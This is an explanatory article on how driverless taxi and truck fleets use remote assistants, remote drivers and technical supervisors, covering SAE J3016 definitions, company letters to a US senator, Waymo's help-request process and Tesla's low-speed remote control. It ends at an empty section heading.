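# Remote assistance, remote driving and technical supervision in driverless vehicle fleets

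## The driving task and the people behind a driverless fleet

Remote assistance, remote driving and technical supervision are ways for people to support road vehicles with no driver on board from a distance. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice while it drives itself. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle from a desk. German law defines technical supervision as the role of a natural person who can approve a vehicle's manoeuvres or deactivate it. Fleet operators, the companies that run driverless taxis and trucks, depend on such staff every day, and some lawmakers want to know far more about these workers than the companies have disclosed.

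Some driverless fleets are already large. Waymo's robotaxis provide more than 400,000 rides a week, according to the company's February blog post *Advice, not control* (2026). Aurora, another American company, runs driverless trucks. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme, published common guidance on how to train and assess remote assistants. In announcing it, the consortium called remote assistance an important function for driverless vehicles (AVSC, 2026).

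Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, which SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and truck industries, first issued in January 2014. The April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, sorts driving automation into six levels and defines the terms on which the levels depend. It is meant to clarify what is left for a human driver to do while the automation is running, and to give lawmakers and engineers a common language. SAE took most of the levels from the German Federal Highway Research Institute and added one. J3016 is voluntary and sets no performance requirements, so a vehicle cannot pass or fail it.

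### The driving task and its limits

On a drive to work, choosing the destination and departure time is strategic. Changing lanes, overtaking and choosing a speed are tactical. The small corrections of wheel and pedals that a driver makes without thinking are operational. J3016 defines the dynamic driving task as the tactical and operational work: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, preparing and carrying out responses to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights or horn. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform this whole task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS because it acts only briefly and then leaves the driver to continue.

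The boundary of the driving task determines whether someone working remotely is taking part in driving. A dispatcher who sends a taxi to a different address makes a strategic choice, which is outside the driving task, while someone who applies the brakes over a radio link performs part of it. A person who suggests a path around roadworks is harder to classify, since planning manoeuvres is part of the task. Under SAE International's definitions, the ADS performs the complete task even while it receives help, and the helper supplies only information or advice.

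Every ADS below Level 5 has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which its maker designed it. These can include location, weather, time of day, speed and the presence of lane markings. SAE International gives the example of a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only in daytime and on prescribed roads. The limits usually reflect what the technology can do, though a company may also set them for business reasons such as revenue.

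The fallback is the response when a failure prevents the ADS from driving reliably or when the vehicle leaves its design domain. Sometimes a person performs the fallback and continues driving. Otherwise, it ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the place, the ADS may be able to leave the traffic lane and park, or it may have to stop where it is, which can block the street.

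A failure can also disable the ADS, for example when main and backup power are both lost. Some vehicles can still stop in their path as a last resort. SAE International calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and classifies it as a vehicle function rather than a fallback, because a disabled ADS cannot perform a fallback.

### A taxi at a closed street

Suppose a driverless taxi in a city centre turns a corner and finds that a works crew has closed the street without notice. The weather is fine, every sensor works, and the street is inside the taxi's design domain. The ADS detects the barrier and brakes. If it can find another route, it takes it, and remote staff don't need to be involved.

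Now suppose the only way past runs through a gap in the cones and across the oncoming lane. The ADS may find no manoeuvre it can carry out. The taxi stops and sends a help request, a message that asks remote staff for information or approval. A remote assistant looks at the taxi's camera images and sends back a path around the works. The ADS follows that path, steering, braking and watching for pedestrians itself. SAE International gives a very similar example of remote assistance. In another of its examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a person looking at the camera images recognises the object as an empty bag.

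If nobody answers, or if the crew turns all traffic back, the trip cannot continue. The ADS pulls over, switches on the hazard lights and waits in a minimal risk condition. Fleet operators describe their systems in much the same way. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that an unusual road closure could lead one of Aurora's trucks to seek help, and that a truck without an answer would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora set this safety requirement for itself, and the letter contains no figures on how often its trucks have had to meet it.

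In J3016, only a system failure or an exit from the design domain triggers the fallback, and a closed street inside the domain is strictly neither. Industry guidance is broader. AVSC (2023) uses "triggers" for any circumstances that exceed what the ADS can handle by design. The ADS then brings the vehicle into a minimal risk condition, and the vehicle can request remote assistance. On this account, the taxi stopped at the barrier is already in a minimal risk condition, and the remote assistant's job is to get it moving again.

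### Level 3 and Level 4

At Level 0 a human driver performs the whole driving task. At Level 1 the automation handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while the driver watches the road and corrects the system. From Level 3 upwards the ADS performs the entire task while it is engaged. A Level 5 system has no design domain, so it can drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled person reasonably could. A taxi whose system works only in certain mapped districts is therefore not Level 5.

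Level 3 and Level 4 differ in who must perform the fallback. At Level 3, a person called the "fallback-ready user" must do it. This person may look away from the road but must react when the ADS issues a request to intervene. The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and the person then takes over or, if necessary, brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. At Level 4, the ADS must be able to perform the fallback and reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. If a passenger in the driver's seat of a Level 4 car on a motorway sleeps past the alert to resume driving, the car must still stop itself safely.

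Some Level 3 systems can also stop the vehicle themselves in favourable circumstances, for instance when there is a clear hard shoulder. They are still Level 3 rather than Level 4 if their design relies on a person for the fallback even occasionally. The levels are mutually exclusive, and SAE International does not allow fractional levels such as 3.5.

Under the 2021 definitions, a fallback-ready user can sit in an office and become a remote driver when a request arrives, so an empty driver's seat does not show that a taxi is Level 4. The level depends on what the people in the office have to do. If the vehicle needs one of them to take over when it fails, it is Level 3, but if they only help it finish trips that it would otherwise safely cut short, it can be Level 4. Claims that a fleet needs its remote staff for service but not for safety depend on this distinction.

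The levels describe the role the designer intends for each actor, not how well anyone performs it. A driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user. The manufacturer assigns the level. SAE International holds that no test or set of tests could conclusively verify it, and that a shortcoming on the road does not by itself change it. A Level 4 label therefore means that the design requires no person for the fallback. Operating data are needed to learn how often the vehicles stop in awkward places, how often they request help, and what happens when the advice they receive is wrong.

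The 2021 edition was the first to treat remote work as a subject of its own. SAE International's announcement, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), lists new terms for remote support and a clearer line between Level 3 and Level 4 among the chief revisions. Assembly, a manufacturing trade magazine, reported that the revision added remote assistance and remote driving as two distinct functions. The committee avoided the word "teleoperation" because authors use it inconsistently. It also advised against using "control" without careful qualification, since engineers, lawyers and the public mean different things by it. Companies still rely on "control" when they describe what their remote staff do not do.

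The definitions given here are from the April 2021 edition, but a newer one may now exist. Nimonik, a standards retailer, lists SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) as current, with a date of 20 September and 52 pages, up from 41. According to the retailer's summary, Level 5 has changed from "full driving automation" to automated driving under all conditions in which humans can drive. A retailer's listing is weaker evidence than an announcement from SAE itself. However, a revision was already due, because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) opened a project in August 2023 to revise its technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021).

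### Who works for a driverless fleet

Much of the public information about these jobs comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey. In February 2026, according to his office, he wrote to seven companies with 14 questions about their remote assistance. His staff argued that this work needs far stricter safeguards when a vehicle has no safety driver than when a person is still behind the wheel. The workforce also includes people he did not ask about, and its members differ in how much they can affect the way a vehicle drives.

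Remote assistants affect a vehicle's driving through advice. At Waymo, they respond to requests rather than watching vehicles continuously, and Waymo describes their replies as advice that the automated driving system (ADS) can use or reject. Remote drivers perform part or all of the driving task or the fallback, and have the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. In SAE International's example, a remote driver brings a campus delivery vehicle back to its yard after it has broken down and parked at the roadside.

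Waymo has a separate crash response team, based in the United States, that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company said that its remote assistance personnel do not steer or drive the vehicles, but that the crash response team, and only that team, could move a stopped one. If the team does so by direct command, that is remote driving as SAE International defines it, however short the distance.

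Dispatchers put vehicles into service and decide where they go, which are strategic choices outside the driving task. Customer support staff answer riders' questions and complaints and have no role in driving under J3016. They affect driving only when they pass on something a rider has noticed or when the company's software allows them to end a trip.

Roadside recovery crews go to vehicles that cannot continue. They may tow the vehicle or, if it has a working steering wheel and pedals, drive it away, and whoever drives it is an ordinary driver while doing so. Depot workers check, repair and maintain the vehicles. They may also drive them around the yard, but they mainly affect driving through their work before the trip, since a fault such as a badly mounted camera will still be there on the road.

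Job titles are an unreliable guide to these differences. J3016 defines each role by what a person is doing at a given moment. A remote assistant may also do other fleet work, and a dispatcher equipped to operate a vehicle remotely becomes a remote driver when doing so. Two companies may therefore use the same title for staff with quite different powers.

SAE International defines the remote assistant and the remote driver in J3016, and others have borrowed its wording. FAME's *Remote assistant* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, repeats the 2021 definition almost word for word. The technical supervisor comes from legislation and has no counterpart among J3016's user categories.

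| Role | Where defined | What the person may do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | J3016 (April 2021), a voluntary document | Give the vehicle information or advice, such as a path around an obstacle, while the ADS drives |
| Remote driver | J3016 (April 2021), a voluntary document | Steer, brake and accelerate in real time, or perform the fallback |
| Technical supervisor | German law (*Technische Aufsicht*) | Release the vehicle's manoeuvres or deactivate it |

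## The case for remote staff who advise and never drive

Six of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned in February 2026 said, in nearly the same terms, that the ADS is the vehicle's only driver and that remote staff supply context it may lack. Waymo, Zoox and Motional said this of their robotaxis, and Aurora said it of its trucks. The other two were May Mobility, a driverless-vehicle company in Michigan, and Nuro, which develops a driving system for carmakers and mobility companies. Tesla, the seventh, also lets its staff drive a vehicle at low speed as a last resort.

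Interiano likened Aurora's remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers today. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compared a help request to "phone-a-friend", the quiz-show lifeline that lets a contestant call someone for a hint. In both comparisons, the person who receives the advice may ignore it and still has to do the job.

### What counts as advice

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's global head of operations, set out the company's position in a letter to Senator Markey dated 17 February 2026. He cited sections 3.23 and 3.24 of SAE International's *J3016* (2021) for the difference between assistance and driving. Section 3.23 defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice by a remote person to a vehicle in driverless operation. Its purpose is "to facilitate trip continuation when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage".

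Under this definition, something on the trip has to prompt the help, so constant watching does not qualify. The help is meant to continue the trip, so preventing a crash is not the assistant's job. The assistant may still give the ADS new goals or tasks, such as a different path through a junction.

Under SAE International's Section 3.24, a remote driver can overrule the ADS and also watches for hazards or completes that work for the system. SAE does not count someone as a remote driver for merely creating conditions that the ADS senses or receives as a message, such as a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. Waymo and its allies similarly treat a remote assistant's message as one more input for the ADS to evaluate.

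Other organisations draw the boundary differently. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) reviewed the competing terms in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* and found that 5GAA, an association of telecoms and car companies, uses "indirect control" for what SAE International calls remote assistance. Waymo, by contrast, titled its public defence of the same activity "Advice, not control". Shi and colleagues propose to separate assistance from driving by how the vehicle's software processes the human input, which matters more under their test than the person's job title or screen.

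Britain's national standards body has loosened the definition of remote assistance. Its 2022 vocabulary adapted J3016 and kept the word "event-driven", but allowed the advice to go to the vehicle's occupants and other road users as well. BSI (2023) kept that extension and dropped "event-driven". It also ruled out any immediate safety-critical intervention, the point that matters most to the American companies.

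The phrase "a situation it cannot manage" is a problem for the companies. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a situation the ADS cannot manage could itself lead to unreasonable risk. If so, some requests would concern safety as well as convenience. The companies reply that the ADS can always stop safely, so what it cannot manage is the rest of the trip. According to McNamara, Waymo's ADS may also seek context as an extra safeguard, even when it could confidently proceed.

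In November 2023, AVSC turned the definition into working guidance with a best practice for vehicles that an ADS drives on every trip. It describes three steps: the vehicle collects data, a trigger shows that it needs help, and the remote assistant responds. The document also gives examples of triggers and of data that a vehicle might send, along with suggestions for training.

Darcyne Foldenauer, AVSC's director, described one of its examples in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary lines lead traffic onto the hard shoulder. The ADS detects the lines but seeks confirmation because the road rules usually forbid driving there. A remote assistant checks the camera and sensor data and confirms, and the ADS follows the lines around the works. This differs from SAE International's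 own construction example, in which the vehicle has no path at all, because here the vehicle has found a path and needs permission to use it.

AVSC separates remote assistance from remote driving, dispatching, remote monitoring and customer support. It classes remote assistance as not safety-critical because nobody expects the assistant to notice a danger and intervene. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, called the AVSC document useful and timely. He told AutoVision News that frequent calls for help might be a problem for a company's costs but not for safety.

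### One help request at Waymo

Suppose a Waymo car approaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern that could mean either the left or the right lane is closed. The ADS, which Waymo calls the Waymo Driver, sends a help request. Only the vehicle can start this exchange, and no one in the office watches for cars that seem to need help.

Waymo's software then matches the request with an available assistant trained and certified for that type of question. Requests range from checking whether a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and McNamara wrote that assistants must pass a separate test for each type. With their accounts, assistants can open only the tools that match their certificates, and they cannot access the systems that enforce this limit.

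The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional rendering of what the ADS has detected. They can also rewind the video to see how the scene developed. Most exchanges consist of a question and an answer. In the example, the car sends a question about which lane the cones are meant to close, and the assistant answers it.

In harder cases, according to Waymo, an assistant can do more than answer a question and can influence the car's path in three ways, each stronger than the last. They can mark a lane as closed and leave the ADS to plan around it. They can ask the car to use a particular lane. In the most complex scenes, they can draw a path for the ADS to consider. In one of the company's examples, a car had to make room for a truck on a narrow street. Waymo's cars do not normally cross private driveways, and the assistant's guidance helped the car make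 more room than it otherwise would have.

While it waits for an answer, which usually takes seconds, the car keeps sensing the street and making its own driving decisions. By the time the answer arrives, the question may no longer matter, because a van has moved or a worker has waved the car through. McNamara wrote that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers. He argued that the raw number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how well the system drives. He declined to publish that number, calling it a trade secret, so nobody outside the company can work out how many requests the ADS failed to resolve alone.

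When an answer does arrive, the ADS checks it against current conditions. In one Waymo video, a car receives a suggested route but detects a cyclist who will soon be in the way, so it waits. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the assistant proposes that it merge back onto the road, and it does. In other cases the car may stop despite the advice, then either resume by itself or wait for a roadside crew to collect it. McNamara wrote that Waymo tests whether every software release refuses unsafe paths.

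The assistant then returns to a general pool and takes the next request from any car in the fleet. Waymo logs each exchange and scores assistants on accuracy and speed. It immediately decertifies an assistant who makes a mistake and requires retraining before they return to live work.

### Why nobody watches the cars

Waymo says that its remote assistants do not monitor vehicles. Markey's letter had compared them to aircraft dispatchers, and McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison. A dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, including the weather and the aircraft's mechanical condition. A remote assistant has no assigned vehicle and may know nothing about a car until its request appears.

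Waymo cares so much about this because SAE International's J3016 defines watching the road in real time, to detect hazards and prepare a response, as part of the driving task. Anyone who did this for a Waymo car would be taking part in the driving, however little they controlled it. J3016 contrasts monitoring with "receptivity", the state of a person who can hear a telephone ring without having listened for it. The term applies to people who must be ready to respond, such as the user of a Level 3 car. A remote assistant waits in a similar way, but Waymo designs its cars to remain safe if nobody responds.

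The arrangement also lets assistants share one queue, because none of them is assigned a particular car. A tired assistant can log out, and the software sends the next task to someone else. The drawback is that nobody on the remote assistance team is responsible for noticing a car that fails to send a request when it should. Koopman identified this as the way the design could become unsafe, with a vehicle "driving confused without realizing it".

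Waymo issued a recall because its cars could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving there, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company halted freeway service across the United States and reported no collisions or injuries from these events. It is unclear from Waymo's published explanation whether any of the cars had requested help. If they had not, even a perfect remote assistant could not have helped them.

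Zoox, unlike Waymo, accepts the word "monitor" for what its remote staff do, but neither company makes them responsible for spotting hazards. Zoox's general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, wrote to Markey that the remote team monitors the fleet, but that an assistant is not "in the loop" until a vehicle sends a request. The assistant's screen then shows what the ADS detects by sight and sound, and what it plans to do next.

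### The Event Response Team

Waymo's Event Response Team, a US-based crash response team, handles situations that the request cycle was not designed for. Its members are the company's most senior assistants and have specialised training. They deal with the police and towing, speak to the rider, and gather photographs, police reports and sensor logs for the company's reports to regulators.

Even after a crash, the ADS pulls over whether or not remote staff confirm the collision. Waymo designed its alerts to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds so that a person can confirm it. Only this team may use a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. No one had used the tool outside training when McNamara wrote.

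Since the team does not otherwise move cars, someone on the scene sometimes has to. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) described a police officer who had to move a Waymo car from the scene of a shooting in Austin, Texas. He took about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute more, in contact with Waymo, to switch off the ADS and drive to a nearby garage. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes. That is quick for a vehicle recovery, but it took up an officer's time at a shooting.

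### How the other companies divide the decision

The six companies agree that the ADS makes the final decision, but they differ over who comes up with the plan. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) sorts remote assistance into perception modification, collaborative path planning, waypoint guidance and trajectory guidance. Waymo's question about the cones resembles perception modification, since the human corrects or completes the car's perception of the street. Motional's usual procedure is closer to collaborative path planning.

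When a Motional vehicle encounters unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops safely and sends the remote assistant a description of the situation and its proposed plan. The assistant may approve the plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get past a blocked area. At an emergency scene, the assistant may also direct the vehicle to move or to stop safely. Samuel Wempe, Motional's head of government relations, wrote that the automated driving system (ADS) carries out a manoeuvre only if the system finds it safe at that moment.

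May Mobility's assistants also approve the vehicle's proposals to act outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, and they can make suggestions, which the ADS may reject, adjust or delay. According to the letters from Zoox and Aurora, their vehicles send a request and a person answers with advice. Nuro gave Markey the least detail, saying that its staff provide "limited, structured input".

| Company | Who proposes | Who approves | If nobody answers or the link fails |
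|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The vehicle asks; the assistant may propose a path | The ADS uses or rejects the advice | The ADS looks for a safe place to pull over if the link is unstable |
| Zoox | The assistant assesses the scene or suggests a path | The ADS decides whether and how to follow | The ADS can stop safely by itself, for example by pulling over |
| Aurora | The assistant advises after the truck's request | The ADS acts only if and when it finds a safe way | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
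| May Mobility | The vehicle proposes, or the assistant suggests | The assistant approves the vehicle's proposal; the ADS must validate any suggestion | The company treats its fallback plans as confidential |
| Motional | The vehicle proposes; the assistant may offer an alternative | The assistant approves; the ADS checks again before moving | The vehicle stays stopped, and field staff may go to it |
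| Nuro | The assistant gives structured input | The ADS overrides input that could create a risk | The vehicle comes to a safe state if it loses all connection |

An assistant who draws a path can introduce an error that the ADS would not have made, while one who approves a ready-made plan can let the vehicle's own error through. The second check by the ADS is better at catching the first kind of error, since it can detect a pedestrian in the path. It can miss a wrong approval because the vehicle requests permission to leave its normal behaviour when it cannot judge the exception alone. If the assistant wrongly allows it to use the shoulder, the ADS will treat a shoulder with no obstacles as safe.

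Motional was the only company to give figures on how its requests have changed. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles. The share is now about 6%, which Wempe attributed to better lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres. Motional also uses the paths its staff have reviewed as training data, which may help remove the need for later requests.

This is good evidence that one type of problem now makes up much less of the work. It is less clear whether the vehicles need less help overall, because the figures are shares of all interactions. The share would also have fallen if the number of obstacles had stayed the same while other types of request grew quickly. Motional gave no rate per mile and did not say what the other 94% now consists of. Waymo claims a material fall in requests per mile but has published no numbers for it.

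### Delay, attack and responsibility

The companies' main practical argument is that advice can arrive late without causing a crash. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its cars and its American centres, and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 30 mph a car covers about 13 metres each second. If pictures took 250 milliseconds to reach a remote driver and the braking command took as long to return, the car would travel nearly 7 metres during those delays, and farther while the driver reacted. A remote assistant can take several seconds to answer because the ADS does the braking.

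Nalevanko wrote that a Zoox robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicted with the real scene, even if the assistant was looking at out-of-date pictures. May Mobility's software also does not execute expired commands. Waymo says that network routes matter more than physical distance, since its two American sites are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay to the vehicles. This claim supports its use of overseas staff, although the delay from overseas is still longer by Waymo's own figures.

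A blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed the limits of this argument. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state, that requests for confirmation rose well above normal at about 5 pm. Answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions on streets that were already disorderly. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

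At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car ended up driving on by itself, and staff or others retrieved the rest by hand. Waymo cautioned that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that it could not always tell whether the help had been necessary. It knew of two cars that first responders had moved.

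This shows that when hundreds of cars send similar requests at once, a delay of seconds can lead to blocked streets, since a car stopped in a junction can hold up other traffic. It is still consistent with the claim that a late answer does not cause a collision. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number that need to send requests.

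The companies also argue that a hacker cannot take over remote steering if the vehicle doesn't have it. Interiano wrote that Aurora's design does not allow anyone, staff or outsider, to control steering, brakes or accelerator remotely. May Mobility said that its assistants have no access to the electronic systems that govern speed, braking and steering. An intruder who stole an assistant's account at either company could send false advice, but it would have no effect unless the ADS accepted it.

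Limiting remote staff to advice reduces what an attacker can do, but the reduction is smaller where the company keeps any tool that moves the car, including Waymo's 2 mph nudge. An attacker could still make many vehicles pull over by cutting their connections, or send plausible bad advice that the ADS might fail to recognise. The companies therefore protect the communication link with encryption and multi-factor login, and Zoox also runs it over a private wireless network that only authorised devices can join.

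The third argument concerns responsibility. J3016 assigns people to roles that do not overlap, although one person may move between them during a trip. If a remote driver can overrule the ADS, someone has to determine which of them was driving at each moment, and the two may be acting on different information about the street. The problem does not arise if remote staff can advise the ADS but not overrule it. Nuro calls its ADS "the only driver and operator of the vehicle" whenever the vehicle is driverless. Motional says its ADS cannot cede driving authority at all.

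Limiting remote staff to advice gives engineers a clear place to look after a crash, but it does less to settle legal questions. SAE International warns that "driver" and "operator" may have legal meanings different from its technical ones. A court could also ask whether bad advice contributed to a crash even though the adviser never drove. Motional told Markey that it had never had a crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. None of the other five companies answered as directly. Aurora repeated that its staff only advise, while Waymo and May Mobility said that the details were confidential.

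### What TÜV SÜD checked

Waymo supports its account with an outside audit. In 2025 it hired TÜV SÜD, a German product testing and certification company, to examine its remote assistance programme. Waymo (2025) announced the result in November, together with a separate audit of its safety case, the structured argument and evidence it uses to decide whether its cars are safe to deploy. The two audits took several months.

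The auditors reviewed how Waymo trains its remote assistance staff and how it puts its remote assistance procedures into practice. They spent several days at one site watching training and live operations. According to McNamara, they also assessed cybersecurity and whether the assistants' work met the definition of remote assistance or amounted to remote driving. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the 2023 AVSC best practice. McNamara wrote that, as far as Waymo knew, no other company had undergone such an audit.

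The audit's finding on the definition is its most useful part, because it is the claim outsiders are least able to check. An auditor who watches assistants at work can see whether they have a steering control. But the published account of the audit comes from Waymo, and the industry wrote the definition that the audit used. Interiano told Markey that Aurora, a member of AVSC, "led the charge" to write the definitions.

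Following the best practice's guidelines does not guarantee that assistants give correct answers. Waymo's announcement contains no figures on how often its assistants were right, how often the ADS rejected their advice, or how long cars waited. It also came out a month before the San Francisco blackout, when the volume of requests exceeded what the procedures were prepared to handle.

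## The case for remote staff who can drive

A remote assistant can only advise the ADS. If the system rejects every suggestion, or finds no safe way to follow one, the vehicle stays where it stopped until somebody reaches it. Some companies therefore want remote staff who can move the vehicle directly. These staff drive over a radio link, so a delay that hardly affects an adviser slows every steering and braking command.

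### What counts as remote driving

J3016 defines remote driving as performing part or all of the driving task, or its fallback, from a distance in real time, with authority to overrule the ADS (2021 wording, reproduced in FAME's *Remote driving*, 2025). Because performing part of the task is enough, someone who only operates the brake from an office is driving remotely.

Under J3016, remote driving is also not driving automation. A car that someone steers from an office is no more automated than the same car with that person in the front seat, though it may still have driver support such as lane keeping. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) therefore lists remote driving under Levels 1 and 2 and remote assistance under Levels 4 and 5.

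In 2022 BSI, Britain's national standards body, adopted SAE International's definition of remote driving, adding only that "remote" means beyond visual line of sight. In April 2023 it replaced that definition with one adapted from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. Under the new definition, any one of steering, braking, removing a brake or accelerating counts as remote driving. So does "monitoring the driving environment with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Someone who watches a car on a screen, ready to press a stop button, is therefore a remote driver even if they never press it.

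The British government's code of practice allowed a trial without a safety driver in the car if someone at a distance had the same oversight, according to *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021), a study by the transport research company TRL. This oversight consists mostly of watching. J3016 treats watching the road as part of the driving task, as the Law Commission does, so their definitions overlap more than the wording suggests. The Law Commission's definition is explicit on this point, which makes it harder for a company to describe a remote safety driver as an observer.

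### One overtaking manoeuvre, two levels

SAE International interviewed Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, after the standard's 2021 revision. She described a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked one. It can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane, so it signals a person in the fleet operations centre. In one version, that person watches through the vehicle's cameras and drives it around the obstacle with a joystick linked to the steering and brakes. In the other, the person sends instructions and the vehicle makes the manoeuvre itself. Wendling classed the first vehicle as Level 3 and the second as Level 4, although an onlooker might see no difference.

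Wendling classifies a vehicle by its fallback, so one that needs someone in an office to take over is Level 3. She also said that handing over the driving task in a safety- and time-critical situation makes no sense even at Level 3. The vehicle has to get through the emergency first and hand over afterwards.

A late handover is worse when the person taking over is remote, because they see the road with a delay. Cummings and colleagues, in a report surveyed by Bogdoll and colleagues, considered network and human delays so critical that they did not regard remote fallback at Level 3 as reasonable. They mostly considered remote driving for slow tasks, up to 15 km/h.

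Bogdoll and colleagues read J3016 a little differently from Wendling, who bases the level on what the design relies on. They base it on who is driving at the time, so a Level 4 system that needs a remote driver to recover drops to Level 1 or 2 for that part of the trip. On both readings, the vehicle is not operating at Level 4 while a human steers it past the obstacle.

A Level 4 fleet can still use remote drivers once the fallback is over. In SAE's campus delivery example, the vehicle parks itself before a remote driver brings it back to the yard. A company could argue that a taxi waiting behind a double-parked van has also stopped safely, and that a remote driver would only be helping it finish the trip. Wendling takes a stricter view, which matters for any company that calls its vehicles Level 4 and keeps a remote driver in reserve.

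### What a remote driver adds

The simplest benefit of remote driving is that it can clear a blocked lane sooner than a recovery crew, which has to travel to the vehicle. At the Austin shooting, a remote driver with a good connection might have moved the Waymo car without taking up a police officer's time.

Remote driving can also get a vehicle across a gap in the area where its ADS can drive. Suppose a driverless shuttle serves two mapped districts with a stretch of unmapped road between them. A remote driver could take over at the edge of the first district and hand control back to the ADS at the second, while the passengers stayed on board. *Remote Driving*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), calls this event-based remote driving. The vehicle usually drives itself and requests a driver when something on the route requires one. In continuous remote driving, a person drives for the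 whole trip.

The two benefits require very different skills and equipment. A remote driver can move a stopped car a few metres at walking pace, with time to check each camera. Crossing a gap means driving among other vehicles at their speed, possibly with passengers on board. It also requires good network coverage along the entire stretch, and the shuttle must be able to stop safely at the boundary if nobody takes over. A shuttle that cannot do this depends on the remote driver for its fallback and does not qualify as Level 4.

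Kalaiyarasan and colleagues found that British developers wanted remote operation for two purposes. It would let them take the safety driver out of the car while keeping a human overseer, and it would help with rare situations, since they doubted that anyone could ever program a response to all of them. Removing the driver also frees space for passengers or goods and lowers staffing costs. Continuous remote driving saves the least money, because each moving vehicle still needs its own driver.

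Other companies combined remote advice with remote driving before Tesla did. Voyage, one of the companies in Bogdoll and colleagues' survey, first sent a stuck vehicle high-level instructions such as "Proceed" or a path to follow. If that failed, a person drove it from a workstation with steering, throttle and brake controls, while separate software limited the speed or stopped the car to prevent a collision.

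### Tesla's last resort and Waymo's 2 mph tool

Tesla uses a similar sequence. Karen Steakley, Tesla's director of public policy, wrote in a letter to Senator Markey on 26 March 2026 that remote staff connect only when the ADS or a rider requests help. They can advise the vehicle or change its path. They can also send commands to move it slowly a short distance forwards or backwards, reboot the system, set a new destination, or lock and unlock the doors. If every other option has failed, they may drive.

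Staff can take control only if the ADS grants them access and the car is moving at 2 mph or less. The software then caps the speed at 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Steakley described a stricter condition, that direct input begins only from a standstill. The software also checks connection quality and vehicle health before it accepts a command. Tesla says the purpose is to move a car out of a bad position promptly, without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff.

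Because the ADS controls access, Tesla's remote driver is less independent than J3016's definition might suggest. This protects against a stolen account or a careless takeover in traffic. It might also leave staff unable to take control of a car whose ADS has failed badly, although the remote reboot may help in some of those cases.

The 2 mph tool used by Waymo's Event Response Team does much less. According to McNamara, it is for a car that has stopped partly in the lane next to the shoulder. The team member can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at fixed steering angles, but cannot steer freely or choose a higher speed.

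| | Tesla's direct control | Waymo's shoulder tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Move a stuck car when other help has failed | Get a stopped car off a fast road |
| When it can start | At 2 mph or less, if the ADS grants access | When the car has stopped |
| Speed | Up to 10 mph | 2 mph |
| Steering | The person controls the vehicle directly | Fixed angles |
| Known use on the road | Yes, including crashes | None by February 2026 |

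McNamara maintained that Waymo has never used remote driving. He said staff "prompt" the car, which leaves open whether the ADS keeps watching for obstacles and can refuse while the car creeps forward. If it does both, the tool resembles strong advice. If the person's command moves the car directly, that is remote driving under J3016, and the British definition would also cover it because accelerating alone is enough. Either way, the low speed limits the possible harm, since a car at 2 mph has 1/25 of the kinetic energy it has at 10 mph.

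### Crashes with a remote person at the controls

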